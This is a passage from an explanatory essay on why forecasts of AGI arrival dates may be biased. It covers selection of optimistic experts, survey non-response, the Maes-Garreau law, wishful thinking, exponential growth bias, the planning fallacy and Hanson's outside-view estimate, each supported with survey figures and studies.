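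Following people from before they choose a career would help to separate the two explanations. If selection is responsible, future AI researchers will already expect earlier dates than their classmates, and the gap should shrink as they learn, as it did in the worked example. If knowledge is responsible, the gap should be small at first and grow with experience. The closest evidence is from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between time in the field and expected dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But this comparison covered only about 200 people, so it could easily have missed a difference of five or ten years. All of them had already published at leading venues, so it included no outsiders.

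Another test would be to recruit outsiders at random, pay them to study the experts' evidence for several months, and then ask for their forecasts. AI Impacts defines the selection bias almost this way, as the difference between experts and random people who became equally well informed. If the recruits' dates came to match the experts', knowledge would explain the original gap. If their dates were still decades later, the remaining gap would come either from hunches the experts had before they became experts or from knowledge that is hard to pass on.

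The staff of an AI company show how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. On tasks suited to AI, 59% of the staff reported finishing in a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. This experience gives staff information about what AI can do. But people who already expected powerful AI soon were also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and they may be more inclined to notice the time AI saves them.

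Comparing employees by their reasons for joining would help separate selection from the influence of what they see at work. Suppose an accountant joined for the pay and an engineer joined because AGI seemed close, and both see many of the same internal demonstrations. If, after two years at the company, both expect AGI soon, what they have seen at work is probably responsible. If only the engineer does, selection is the better explanation.

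The first filter may have mattered more when AGI was a small, unfashionable specialty than it does now, when AI is a huge industry and people enter it for many reasons. That would fit the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 result, in which superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

### People who do not answer

Even a survey can favor some forecasts over others if people who expect early dates are more willing to reply. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one group of survey forecasters as, roughly, junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The much broader 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance at 50% by 2047. The surveys took place at different times, but who took part probably explains some of the gap.

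Of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted, 17% took part in its 2022 survey and 15% in its 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues consider this normal for a survey of its size. They cite an analysis in which the median response rate across 199 surveys was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations were expected to get closer to 10%. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if the people who reply hold similar views to those who don't.

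Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Most of these characteristics had no significant relationship with forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence, so their uneven representation should have little effect on the results.

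Respondents with an undergraduate education in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and researchers from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average. Respondents educated in Asia made up about 39% of those who gave both an HLMI forecast and a place of study. Correcting for the lower response rate would raise their share to about 46% and make the average date a little less than a year earlier, so this bias makes the published date slightly too late.

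Public records cannot show what non-respondents think about AI. In AI Impacts' account of its methods, the project's lead researcher, Katja Grace, acknowledges that AI safety researchers are probably more eager to take part and that some people refuse because of their opinions. Other facts suggest that the resulting bias was limited. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts didn't dominate. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered finished it, so few people quit after seeing the questions.

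A small informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone invited, had refused because of their opinions. If all of them think HLMI will never arrive, and the respondents represent everyone else, the whole field's average probability would reach 50% in the year the respondents' average reaches 54.6%, because 91.5% of 54.6% is 50%. The respondents' average rises by nearly two percentage points a year up to 2047 and more slowly after that, so the date would move only a few years later. A bias of several decades would require many more sceptics among the non-respondents.

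Müller and Bostrom had a harder problem, because two of their four groups had attended conferences that they had organised or hosted. They ran their survey in 2012 and 2013, with their lower bar for HLMI:

| Group | Replied | Invited | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 88 | 2048 |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 111 | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 250 | 2050 |
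| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 100 | 2050 |
| **All** | **170** | **549** | **2040** |

People from the AGI conferences made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied. The overall median is the same as theirs, and eight to ten years earlier than any other group's. A reader who saw only the total would mistake the expectations of AGI enthusiasts for those of AI experts in general. The averages also left out anyone who ticked "never", which seven people did for the 50% question. Grace and colleagues counted such answers as 100 million years, which keeps the sceptics in the result.

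Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research, had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, but he refused to take part, replying, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even writing the questionnaire was a waste of time. His refusal illustrates the worry, since his answer would probably have been very late or "never".

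To find out whether other non-respondents thought the same, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three replied. The one from the conference gave a later date than that group's median, and the two most-cited authors gave dates 25 years earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that non-respondents expected later dates, but warned that the sample was too small to be confident. The check also missed the people who mattered most, because anyone as opposed to the survey as Dreyfus would have ignored the second request too.

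### The small field of brain emulation

Both filters could be stronger for whole brain emulation, because so few people work on it. In the worked example, the most optimistic tenth entered the field, and their initial forecasts were 35 years too early. If only the most optimistic one in a thousand entered, their initial forecasts would be 67 years too early, and would still be about 34 years too early after they had moved halfway towards the evidence. This is an extreme case, since it assumes that optimism alone decides who enters.

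Many people whose work is relevant to brain emulation probably chose it for other reasons. A neuroscientist who maps the connections in a fly's brain may want to understand flies and have no opinion on copying a human mind. Such people should be less selected for expecting early dates than those who call themselves emulation researchers, and they know much of what a forecaster needs to know. But they have little reason to publish an arrival date for emulation. People who chose the field because they hope to see it succeed are the most likely to offer one.

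Opinion about emulation varies sharply with who is asked. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. Whole brain emulation was selected by 46% of the group surveyed at AGI conferences, but by none of the 29 respondents from the most-cited AI authors. A journalist's impression of the support for emulation would therefore have depended on which group they interviewed. However, the approaches respondents selected had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave for human-level AI, so those who favoured emulation did not stand out as unusually early forecasters.

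Research on digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience, including brain simulations) is a similarly small field. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, recruited largely through research groups, professional networks and personal contacts. They warn that their sample probably over-represents people who consider digital minds plausible or important. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such minds will exist by 2050. They also cite a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers and members of the US public, in which both groups gave a median date of 2050 for AI with subjective experience.

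The 67 experts' date matches the public's, though a strong selection effect should have made it earlier. But Caviola and Saad counted only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, which is a harder target than subjective experience of any kind. The experts may therefore have been somewhat more optimistic than this match suggests.

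## Predicting it within one's own lifetime

Some people have a personal stake in an early arrival date because they hope that advanced AI or brain emulation will save them from dying. The Maes-Garreau law is the supposed tendency to predict that a longed-for technology will arrive just within one's own lifetime. A related folk theory holds that AI is always about 20 years away, whoever makes the forecast. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly on a dataset of public predictions that MIRI commissioned.

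### Where the law came from

Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, named the Maes-Garreau law in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. They expected a superhuman AI to develop the technology, so they thought they only had to stay alive until that AI existed. Their predicted dates for it seemed to cluster just before the years in which they could expect to die.

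In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the dates people had publicly predicted for mind uploading with the years they would turn 70. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote that the two matched for every person. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check this.

The journalist Joel Garreau had suspected the same of other technologies, so Kelly added Garreau's name to the law. Kelly also gathered predictions of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future unimaginable. Half of them placed it within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone lives to 100. This is weak support, since few people live that long and the law is about most predictions, not half.

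Kelly's law is also less specific than what Maes observed. Under the law, most favourable predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime, and for a 30-year-old almost any date in the next 50 years would fit. Only a cluster near the end of life would suggest that the lifespan shapes the forecast. The Technium also offers an explanation that involves no hope of rescue: people struggle to picture the world after their own death, so they place whatever they can imagine before it.

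Forecasters can also use their own lifetime as a reference point for late predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks labels anything he expects after 2049 "Not In My Lifetime."

### A comfortable distance

The rival theory is that forecasters choose dates that help their reputations. As Armstrong and Sotala (2012) explain, someone who says "in 20 years" gets credit for working on something relevant, but nobody can prove them wrong during their career. A forecast of two years would soon be checked, and a forecast of 100 years would interest few people.

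The two theories imply different effects of age. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old both expect to live to 80. If each predicts that AI will arrive at the end of their life, the younger will say 50 years and the older 20. If they instead prefer a comfortable distance, both will say 20 years.

They also disagree about what one person does as time passes. Someone guided by their lifespan keeps the same date, while someone who prefers a fixed distance moves it back by a year every year. The useful measure is a slope:

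*slope = change in forecast date / change in calendar year*

If forecasters always place arrival a fixed number of years away, plotting the predicted arrival year against the year of the forecast gives a slope of 1. A stable estimate of the arrival year gives a slope of 0, and good news about progress gives a negative slope. The test needs the same people each time. With fresh samples, the lifespan theory also gives a slope of about 1, because older forecasters are replaced by younger ones, who can expect to die later.

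### Do older people give nearer dates?

Armstrong first looked at lifespans in a 2012 blog post, *AI timeline predictions*. Sotala supplied the figures, counting one prediction per person and assuming that everyone lives to 80, or to their current age if they were already older. For 37 people, he listed the gap between the predicted arrival of AI and the forecaster's expected death:

| Predicted arrival of AI | People |
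|---|---|
| More than 20 years before death | 6 |
| 11 to 20 years before | 3 |
| 0 to 10 years before | 9 |
| 1 to 10 years after | 5 |
| 11 to 20 years after | 4 |
| More than 20 years after | 10 |

Armstrong saw no evidence for the law, because only six of the 37 predictions (16%) fell within five years of the expected death in either direction. The 2012 paper used 55 predictions and found 12 (22%) in that range. But six of 37 is slightly more than an even spread would produce. Of the 37 predictions, 33 fell between 41 years before the expected death and 59 years after it, and if those 33 were spread evenly, three or four would fall in the 11-year window.

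The decade before expected death also contains the most predictions, as the law would predict. But nine people are very few, and the predictions could cluster there even if a wish to be saved did not influence them. A 50-year-old has about 30 years left on Sotala's assumption, and the median prediction in AI Impacts' version of the data was also 30 years ahead. One reader of the post suggested the right comparison, pairing the predictions with ages at random and counting how many still fall near death.

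AI Impacts instead correlated people's ages with the number of years they expected to wait for AI. The correlation was −0.017, which is almost nothing. The standard 95% interval for a correlation *r* based on *n* people is:

*tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))*

The interval runs from −0.26 to +0.23 if all 65 entries in the cleaned dataset have a known age, and from −0.34 to +0.31 if only 37 do, as in Sotala's list.

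Suppose the forecasters' ages have a standard deviation of 12 years and their predicted waits have one of 25 years. If each extra year of age shortened the wait by a full year, as the strict law implies, the correlation would be −12/25, or −0.48. Both intervals exclude that value but include −0.24, the correlation if the effect were half as strong.

Extreme predictions could weaken the test further. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* mentions one made in 2012 for the year 3012. Including it in the correlation would raise the standard deviation of the waits to more than 100 years, and even the strict law would then produce a correlation of only about −0.1. A rank correlation would avoid the problem because it uses only the order of the dates.

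Such outliers affect surveys of researchers less, because the analysts work with the logarithm of the wait. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers one standard deviation more senior expected a wait about 10% longer (95% interval from 15% shorter to 42% longer), whereas the law implies a shorter one. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers who had earned their first degree longer ago gave slightly shorter waits, but the coefficient (−0.089) was barely larger than its standard error (0.077). Neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero.

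None of these tests singles out people who hope to live forever. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that the effect should be stronger for uploading or the singularity, which might save a person's life fairly directly, than for human-level AI, which would not. The law has therefore failed in tests on human-level AI, where people have the weakest motive to predict an arrival within their lifetime. The only test on uploading, the case Maes described, is her own, and she didn't keep the data.

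### Does the date keep receding?

The predictions in Armstrong's post were a poor fit for the stereotype that AI is always 20 to 30 years away, but more than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years away. In the 2012 paper, 34 of 95 predictions (36%) put it 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong chose the range after looking at the data, which tends to exaggerate a peak, so this one is weaker evidence than if he had named the range in advance. His method may also have enlarged the peak, because he took the midpoint of any range, so "some time in the next 40 years" could become 20 years.

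The peak also varied across groups. AI Impacts reports that when Armstrong later sorted the predictions by profession, 47% of futurists' predictions were 10 to 25 years away, but only 27% of those by AI researchers outside AGI were. It is odd that these researchers showed the pattern so weakly if people choose the distance to protect a career in AI.

Unbiased forecasters could also produce a peak at 20 years if, for example, the evidence in 2010 pointed to 2030. The peak becomes suspicious if it moves with the calendar, and there is some sign that it did. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the median predicted date was 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for later ones, but the waits between prediction and predicted date were similar. The share of people expecting AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two groups, which could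 easily be chance. The correlation between the year of a prediction and its wait was only 0.13. However, most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so waits had little time to change.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and inferred that recent ones probably shared their flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Of three forecasts made in 1990 for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, only the first two could have failed by 2012. Failed predictions are therefore mostly short-range. If the whole collection is just as short-range, the newer predictions must include fewer long-range ones than the older predictions did.

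Even a slope of exactly 1 can be reasonable. Suppose someone thinks that AGI, if it doesn't exist yet, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. Their median wait is:

*ln(0.5) / ln(1 − 0.034) ≈ 20 years*

Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in 20 years, and ten years later still expects it in 20 years. The two forecasts are consistent only if those ten years brought no useful news about how hard AGI is, which is difficult to believe of any recent decade.

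Predictions made before 1980 do not fit a fixed wait very well. All six in the dataset gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, and the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 64. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years.

Researchers who didn't volunteer a date may have been less optimistic. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey of more than 60 people, the median wait was 50 years. AI Impacts compared it with other surveys, in which medians of 20 to 40 years were common. Michie apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so the true median could have been somewhat lower.

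*Forecasting AI Progress* comes closest to the right slope test because it reports 2019 forecasts from 49 people who also took the 2016 survey. Their combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 14 years, from 2062 to 2076. If they had kept HLMI the same number of years away, the date would have moved by a little over three years. However, the change was not statistically significant, so the panel data can't distinguish a slope of 1 (the date moves back a year for each year that passes) from a slope of 0 (the date stays the same).

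Since 2022, predicted AGI dates have moved sharply earlier, as AI Impacts' surveys showed. According to 80,000 Hours, the 2023 forecast by Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters, also put AGI considerably earlier than its forecast from the year before. If people always said "20 years", their predicted dates would move later each year. A wish to avoid being proved wrong also explains the recent forecasts poorly, since anyone who now gives a high chance of AGI before 2028 will still be working when that date arrives.

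### What experiments show about hope

Outside AI, psychologists can randomly assign which outcome a person hopes for and test whether it changes their forecast. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed this research in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* and concluded that the evidence for wishful thinking was limited, although most people take it for granted. They also discussed how wanting an outcome can make people less optimistic about it.

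Forecasts that look like wishful thinking may instead result from attention to the outcome. *Predicting World Cup results* describes how researchers promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next game. Those people rated the team's chances higher than did people who would be paid if its opponent won. In a follow-up, the researchers drew attention to one team without offering money, and people again thought that team more likely to win, so attention alone may explain the first result. If the same holds for AGI, people who think about it every day may expect it sooner, whether they want it or fear it.

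Later experiments gave better evidence of wishful thinking and narrowed down when it occurs. According to *The Desirability Bias In Predictions*, people are often realistic about how likely something is but lean towards what they want when they have to make an arbitrary guess. *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* (2022) found the bias in six studies in which people's uncertainty came from lack of knowledge as well as chance.

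It seems easy for hope to influence forecasts of arrival dates, since nobody knows what AGI will require and naming a single year is close to guessing. Hope may have less influence when people are asked for probabilities. That would fit AI Impacts' surveys, in which answers implied later dates when respondents were asked how likely arrival was within a fixed number of years, but no one has shown that hope causes the difference.

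AI Impacts proposed testing directly for wishful thinking in AI forecasts by checking whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports such a test of 289 researchers, who rated the likely effect on humanity from extremely bad to extremely good. Each one-unit increase in expected benefit was associated with a predicted wait about 3% shorter, with a 95% interval from 24% shorter to 24% longer. For a 40-year wait, that interval includes effects of about ten years in either direction. A real effect could also be hidden if some people think AI will turn out badly *because* it will arrive before society is ready.

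### Reasons to want a late date

Fear of AGI could push dates too late by the same mechanism, since people may prefer to think that a threat is far away. But *Not by desire alone* reports that people play down unwanted events less often than they play up wanted ones, so fear may have a weaker effect than hope. The survey of 289 researchers used a scale that covered both hope and fear, and it found no clear sign that either influenced forecasts.

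Other people may be attached to the idea that human minds are special. Attributing that motive to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is easy but does not answer his arguments. Open Philanthropy (2016) calls his critique the most substantive of the field's early years, and its reviewer guesses that the critique would have seemed persuasive at the time.

Researchers who built their careers on older methods might also resist the idea that a newer one will soon succeed. If so, the most cited researchers should give later dates, because they have the most to lose. In the 2016 survey, they gave slightly earlier dates, but the difference was not significant. Citations are only a rough measure of this motive, since a famous researcher may have pioneered the method that is now succeeding.

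Forecasts about the respondents' own job are more suggestive. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, researchers educated in Europe expected machines to be able to replace surgeons in 46 years and AI researchers in 80. The figures were 41 and 124 years for those educated in North America, and 31 and 109 for those educated in Asia. The later dates for AI researchers are flattering to the respondents, but they might also come from knowledge, because people know the difficulties of their own job better than those of other jobs. Asking surgeons the same two questions would help distinguish these explanations. If surgeons put surgery last, the late date for AI researchers is probably due more to respondents judging their own job than to any insight into AI.

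## Misjudging fast growth and long projects

Forecasters can get a date wrong even without wishful thinking. Psychologists have found two relevant errors of judgement, which also appear in everyday subjects such as loans and student theses. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage, should make predicted arrival dates too late. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, should make them too early.

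### Underestimating exponential growth

A quantity that starts at 1 reaches 64 after three years if it doubles every six months, but only 7 if it gains 1 every six months. In both cases it is 2 after the first six months, so the two kinds of growth are easy to confuse early on. Someone who mistakes doubling for steady addition will expect the quantity to reach 64 after 31.5 years instead of three.

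In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar summarise the result in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* and illustrate the difficulty with an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years from 1971 to 1975. The best prediction for 1980 is 22,026, which many readers find hard to believe.

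If a quantity really multiplies by *e^b* each year, most people in the 1975 experiment answered as if it multiplied by about *e^(βb)*, where β is the share of the growth rate that they took into account. That share was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example *b* is 1, so the two predictions for 1980 are:

*correct: 148 × e^5 ≈ 22,000*

*typical, from numbers: 148 × e^(0.20 × 5) ≈ 400*

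The typical answer is even lower than 613, which is what you would get by adding the last year's increase five more times. For arrival dates, the time to reach a given level matters more than the level in a given year. Someone who uses a fifth of the actual growth rate will expect every level to take five times as long to reach, so they would expect the index to reach 22,026 in 2000 instead of 1980.

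People extrapolate falling series much better than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students series that shrank by a constant percentage, with 30 seconds for each problem. Some students predicted a value for 1980. The best quarter of them were accurate, and the median student's prediction implied more than half the true rate of decline. Other students predicted the year in which the series would reach a given level. The correct answer was always 1980, and about three-quarters of their answers were 1982 or earlier. A forecaster who extrapolates the falling cost of computing may therefore make a smaller error than one who extrapolates the rising amount of computing a dollar buys, although both describe the same trend.

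*Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2007) reports a related error in household finance, using a 1983 national survey of 4,103 American households. Interviewers asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments. People first guessed the total they would repay, then the interest rate it implied. The most common total was $1,200, which implies an annual rate of about 35% rather than 20%, because the borrower repays part of the loan every month and so doesn't have the full $1,000 for the whole year. More than 98% of respondents gave a rate that was too low for their own total, and the median error was 25 percentage points.

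Misjudged growth can explain this mistake, as Stango and Zinman prove, but so can simpler confusions. The interviewers did not specify which kind of interest rate they meant, and about a fifth of respondents just divided the extra cost by the price. Most of the others gave an even lower rate. In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, another Stango and Zinman draft on the same survey, 3,066 people answered below that simple rate and only 240 above it. The error also seems to matter outside surveys. Stango and Zinman's *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) found that more-biased households borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences.

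Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, reviewed a seminal and increasingly cited study of how people extrapolate exponential growth and judged it seriously flawed. The values of β above may therefore be unreliable, but the evidence for the bias doesn't depend on any single study. *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* reports an experiment that paid a representative sample of Americans for accuracy, and about a third of them seemed to ignore compounding altogether.

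The COVID-19 pandemic prompted a new round of experiments. The researchers behind *Intuition and exponential growth* asked people to estimate future case numbers and described the same spread in two ways, as a daily growth rate or as a doubling time:

| Description of the spread | Share biased | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 65% | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubles every 8 days | 41% | 15,000 | 13,105 |
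| 26% a day | 90% | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubles every 3 days | 67% | 256,000 | 997,376 |

People showed the bias more often when growth was faster, and less often when growth was expressed as doubling times. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people's estimates were much more accurate when the graph's vertical axis was logarithmic, so that each equal step up the axis multiplied the number of cases by the same amount.

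Knowing about the bias offers little protection. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of the people estimating case numbers expected others to guess too low, yet they made the same error themselves. According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, mathematical training does not remove the bias either. More data also does not help, as the title of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* indicates.

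### Misreading progress on AI tests

Much of the evidence about AI progress comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Their scores can't double forever because they stop at 100%. A common way to compare gains at different levels is to use the log-odds of a score *p*:

*log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))*

The ratio inside the brackets is the number of right answers for each wrong one. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles it, and so does a rise from 10% to about 18%, or from 50% to about 67%. On this scale all three gains are about the same size, although the first adds two points and the last adds 17. Near the top, the same step adds fewer points again, taking a system from 90% to about 95%.

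The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of scale. If a system rises from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps up that pace in log-odds, it will go from 2% to 98% in about five and a half years. If it instead gains two percentage points every six months, it will take 24 years. Both forecasts fit the data from the first six months.

Todd admits to a version of this mistake. His forecasts from early 2025 were too slow partly because he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Simple doubling is close to the log-odds rule at low scores, but fails above 50%. He also says that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, not a bias. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for both problems,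 and his later forecasts were more accurate.

It is hard to say how much exponential growth bias affects forecasts of AGI dates. AI researchers often plot progress on logarithmic graphs, so they should be less prone to the bias than the public. The bias makes forecast dates too late only if growth is exponential and continues. A forecaster who extends an exponential trend past the point where it levels off will predict too early a date. Even a forecaster who extrapolates perfectly can't date AGI without knowing what level of computing power or test performance it requires. Researchers could test whether the bias affects forecasts by giving AI forecasters a short quiz of number series and checking whether those who do worst also give the latest dates.

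### Underestimating one's own projects

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) ran the standard experiments on the planning fallacy, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked students to predict when they would finish academic and other tasks, then recorded when they did. In one study, described in lecture slides by Brunnermeier et al. (2008), *The Planning Fallacy*, more than 100 psychology students each chose two tasks they expected to complete within a week. In the best-known result, students predicted on average that their theses would take 33.9 days but needed 55.5, according to Changing Minds' *Planning Fallacy*, an overrun of 64%.

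Buehler and colleagues found that people make these predictions by imagining each step of the work instead of recalling how long similar work has taken. Such a scenario requires many things to go right. If a project has ten steps and each has an independent 90% chance of going to plan, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. People remember their earlier delays but explain them in ways that make them seem irrelevant. For example, a student whose last essay was late because of a broken laptop treats that as a one-off and allows no extra time for the next essay, even though flu or another problem could delay it.

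The same researchers found that people do not underestimate how long *other* people's tasks will take. An observer doesn't have the plan in mind and has no reason to excuse the person's past delays. This distinguishes the planning fallacy from general optimism about the future. It also implies that, in technology forecasts, only the people building the technology should tend to give dates that are too early. If observers underestimate exponential growth, their dates should be too late.

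Recent AI forecasts fit this pattern, since company leaders have been slightly too optimistic and most outsiders have expected slower progress than occurred. The planning fallacy is one possible reason for the leaders' optimism, and the need to impress investors is another. The effect of the fallacy is also modest. An overrun of 64% would turn a three-year plan into five years and a 20-year plan into 33, so it could put decades between two forecasts only if the project was already expected to take decades. The 64% figure comes from student theses, and nobody knows whether it applies to AI research.

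It is also unclear whether AGI counts as the forecaster's own project. An engineer predicting when their team will finish its next model is in the same position as the students, and so are the leaders of brain simulation projects, some of whom have missed their own deadlines. But a researcher who predicts when *anyone* will build AGI is mostly forecasting the work of strangers, and should be closer to an observer. It would help to ask staff at several AI companies when their own company and a rival will each reach the same milestone. If the planning fallacy is at work, the forecasts for their own company should prove too early by a larger margin.

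### Treating a first success as a share of the distance

Some of AI's founders gave dates that were far too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years later. Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would do any human work within 20 years was even less accurate. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

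In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky said he had been misquoted, but the article became a standard example of early optimism. Armstrong and Sotala cite it to illustrate the claim that AI was imminent.

These men were predicting the results of their own work, so the planning fallacy could apply. They also had real successes to extrapolate from. Newell and Simon's programs had proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, which no machine had done before. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought such successes had misled them. He called the mistake the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Someone who commits it treats an early success as measurable progress towards the final goal, as if climbing a tree were a step towards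 reaching the moon.

The arithmetic behind such a forecast is simple:

*total time = time spent so far / share of the distance covered*

A team that has worked for two years and thinks it has done 20% of the work will expect the project to take ten years in total. If the true share is 2%, the project will take 100 years at the same pace. If the team's method can't reach the goal, the share is zero and no amount of time will be enough. The team knows how long it has worked, but it has to guess the share because nobody knows how much work the whole project requires.

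Dreyfus's argument concerns what an early success can prove, and it does not show that general intelligence is still far off. His criticism fit the programs of the 1960s, which followed rules written by people and never developed into general intelligence. Neural networks, which learn from data, have gone much further. A critic who dismissed each of their successes as no real progress toward general intelligence would have repeatedly underestimated AI over the past decade.

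### Inside and outside views

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is to base the forecast on how long similar projects took, which is called the outside view. This replaces the inside view, which relies on details of the project itself, such as the chapters still to write. The essay *Planning Fallacy*, on the forum LessWrong, advises ignoring everything special about the current project, even though the answer will sound "hideously long".

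The remedy works for a thesis because there are thousands of other theses. AGI has no obvious set of similar cases, so the forecast depends on which set the forecaster chooses. As Armstrong and Sotala explain, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's argument is an outside view. He groups AI with transistor counts, hard drives and other technologies that have improved exponentially, and infers that AI will do the same. This leads him to an early date, and he has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test (pass for human in conversation) by 2029. A sceptic could also take an outside view, but group today's forecasts with those of Simon and Minsky and infer that AGI is much further off than its builders think.

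Experience with forecasting contests doesn't clearly favour either view. According to Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, recommends balancing the two. The strongest predictor of becoming a superforecaster is a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself, which is compatible with using both views.

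### Hanson's estimate from past progress

The economist Robin Hanson tried to give AGI a proper outside view by asking about the past instead of the future. He informally asked AI experts how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. The typical answer, which he published in 2012, was 5 to 10% of the way. At a constant pace, the whole journey would then take:

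*20 / 0.10 = 200 years*

*20 / 0.05 = 400 years*

Since 20 of those years had already passed, 180 to 380 remained. The estimate also matters for brain emulation. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulated human minds, and Bayesian Investor says one of the book's most important assumptions is that other kinds of AGI will arrive late, because otherwise ordinary AI would arrive before emulations.

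Hanson's method has the advantage of asking experts about the last 20 years of their own subfield, which they have seen, rather than about the future. But it produced a very different answer from asking for a date directly. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which began the same year, experts gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, at least a century and a half earlier than Hanson's figures imply. The two groups of experts were different, and Müller and Bostrom set a fairly low bar, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap, which looks more like an effect of what the experts were asked.

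The blogger Scott Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside a proper survey and used informal conversations that better suited his views. Bayesian Investor replied that careful sampling and the outside view each guard against a different error, so a forecaster should consider both results.

A more serious problem is the constant pace. Bayesian Investor points out that the experts Hanson relied on did not agree on whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down. This affects the result far more than the difference between 5% and 10%. The table compares a constant pace with one that doubles every ten years:

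| Distance covered in the first 20 years | Years left at a constant pace | Years left if the pace doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 30 |
| 5% | 380 | 39 |

At the faster pace, the same expert answers from 2012 give dates between about 2042 and 2051, close to the survey's median. Assuming a constant pace without evidence would be exponential growth bias, but Hanson had reasons. He expected AI progress to slow relative to the economy, partly because improvements in computer hardware were slowing.

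The percentages themselves are also doubtful. To say that a field has come 5% of the way to human level, an expert has to estimate the whole distance, which Simon and Minsky underestimated. Hanson's experts may have overestimated it by picturing every remaining difficulty and none of the shortcuts.

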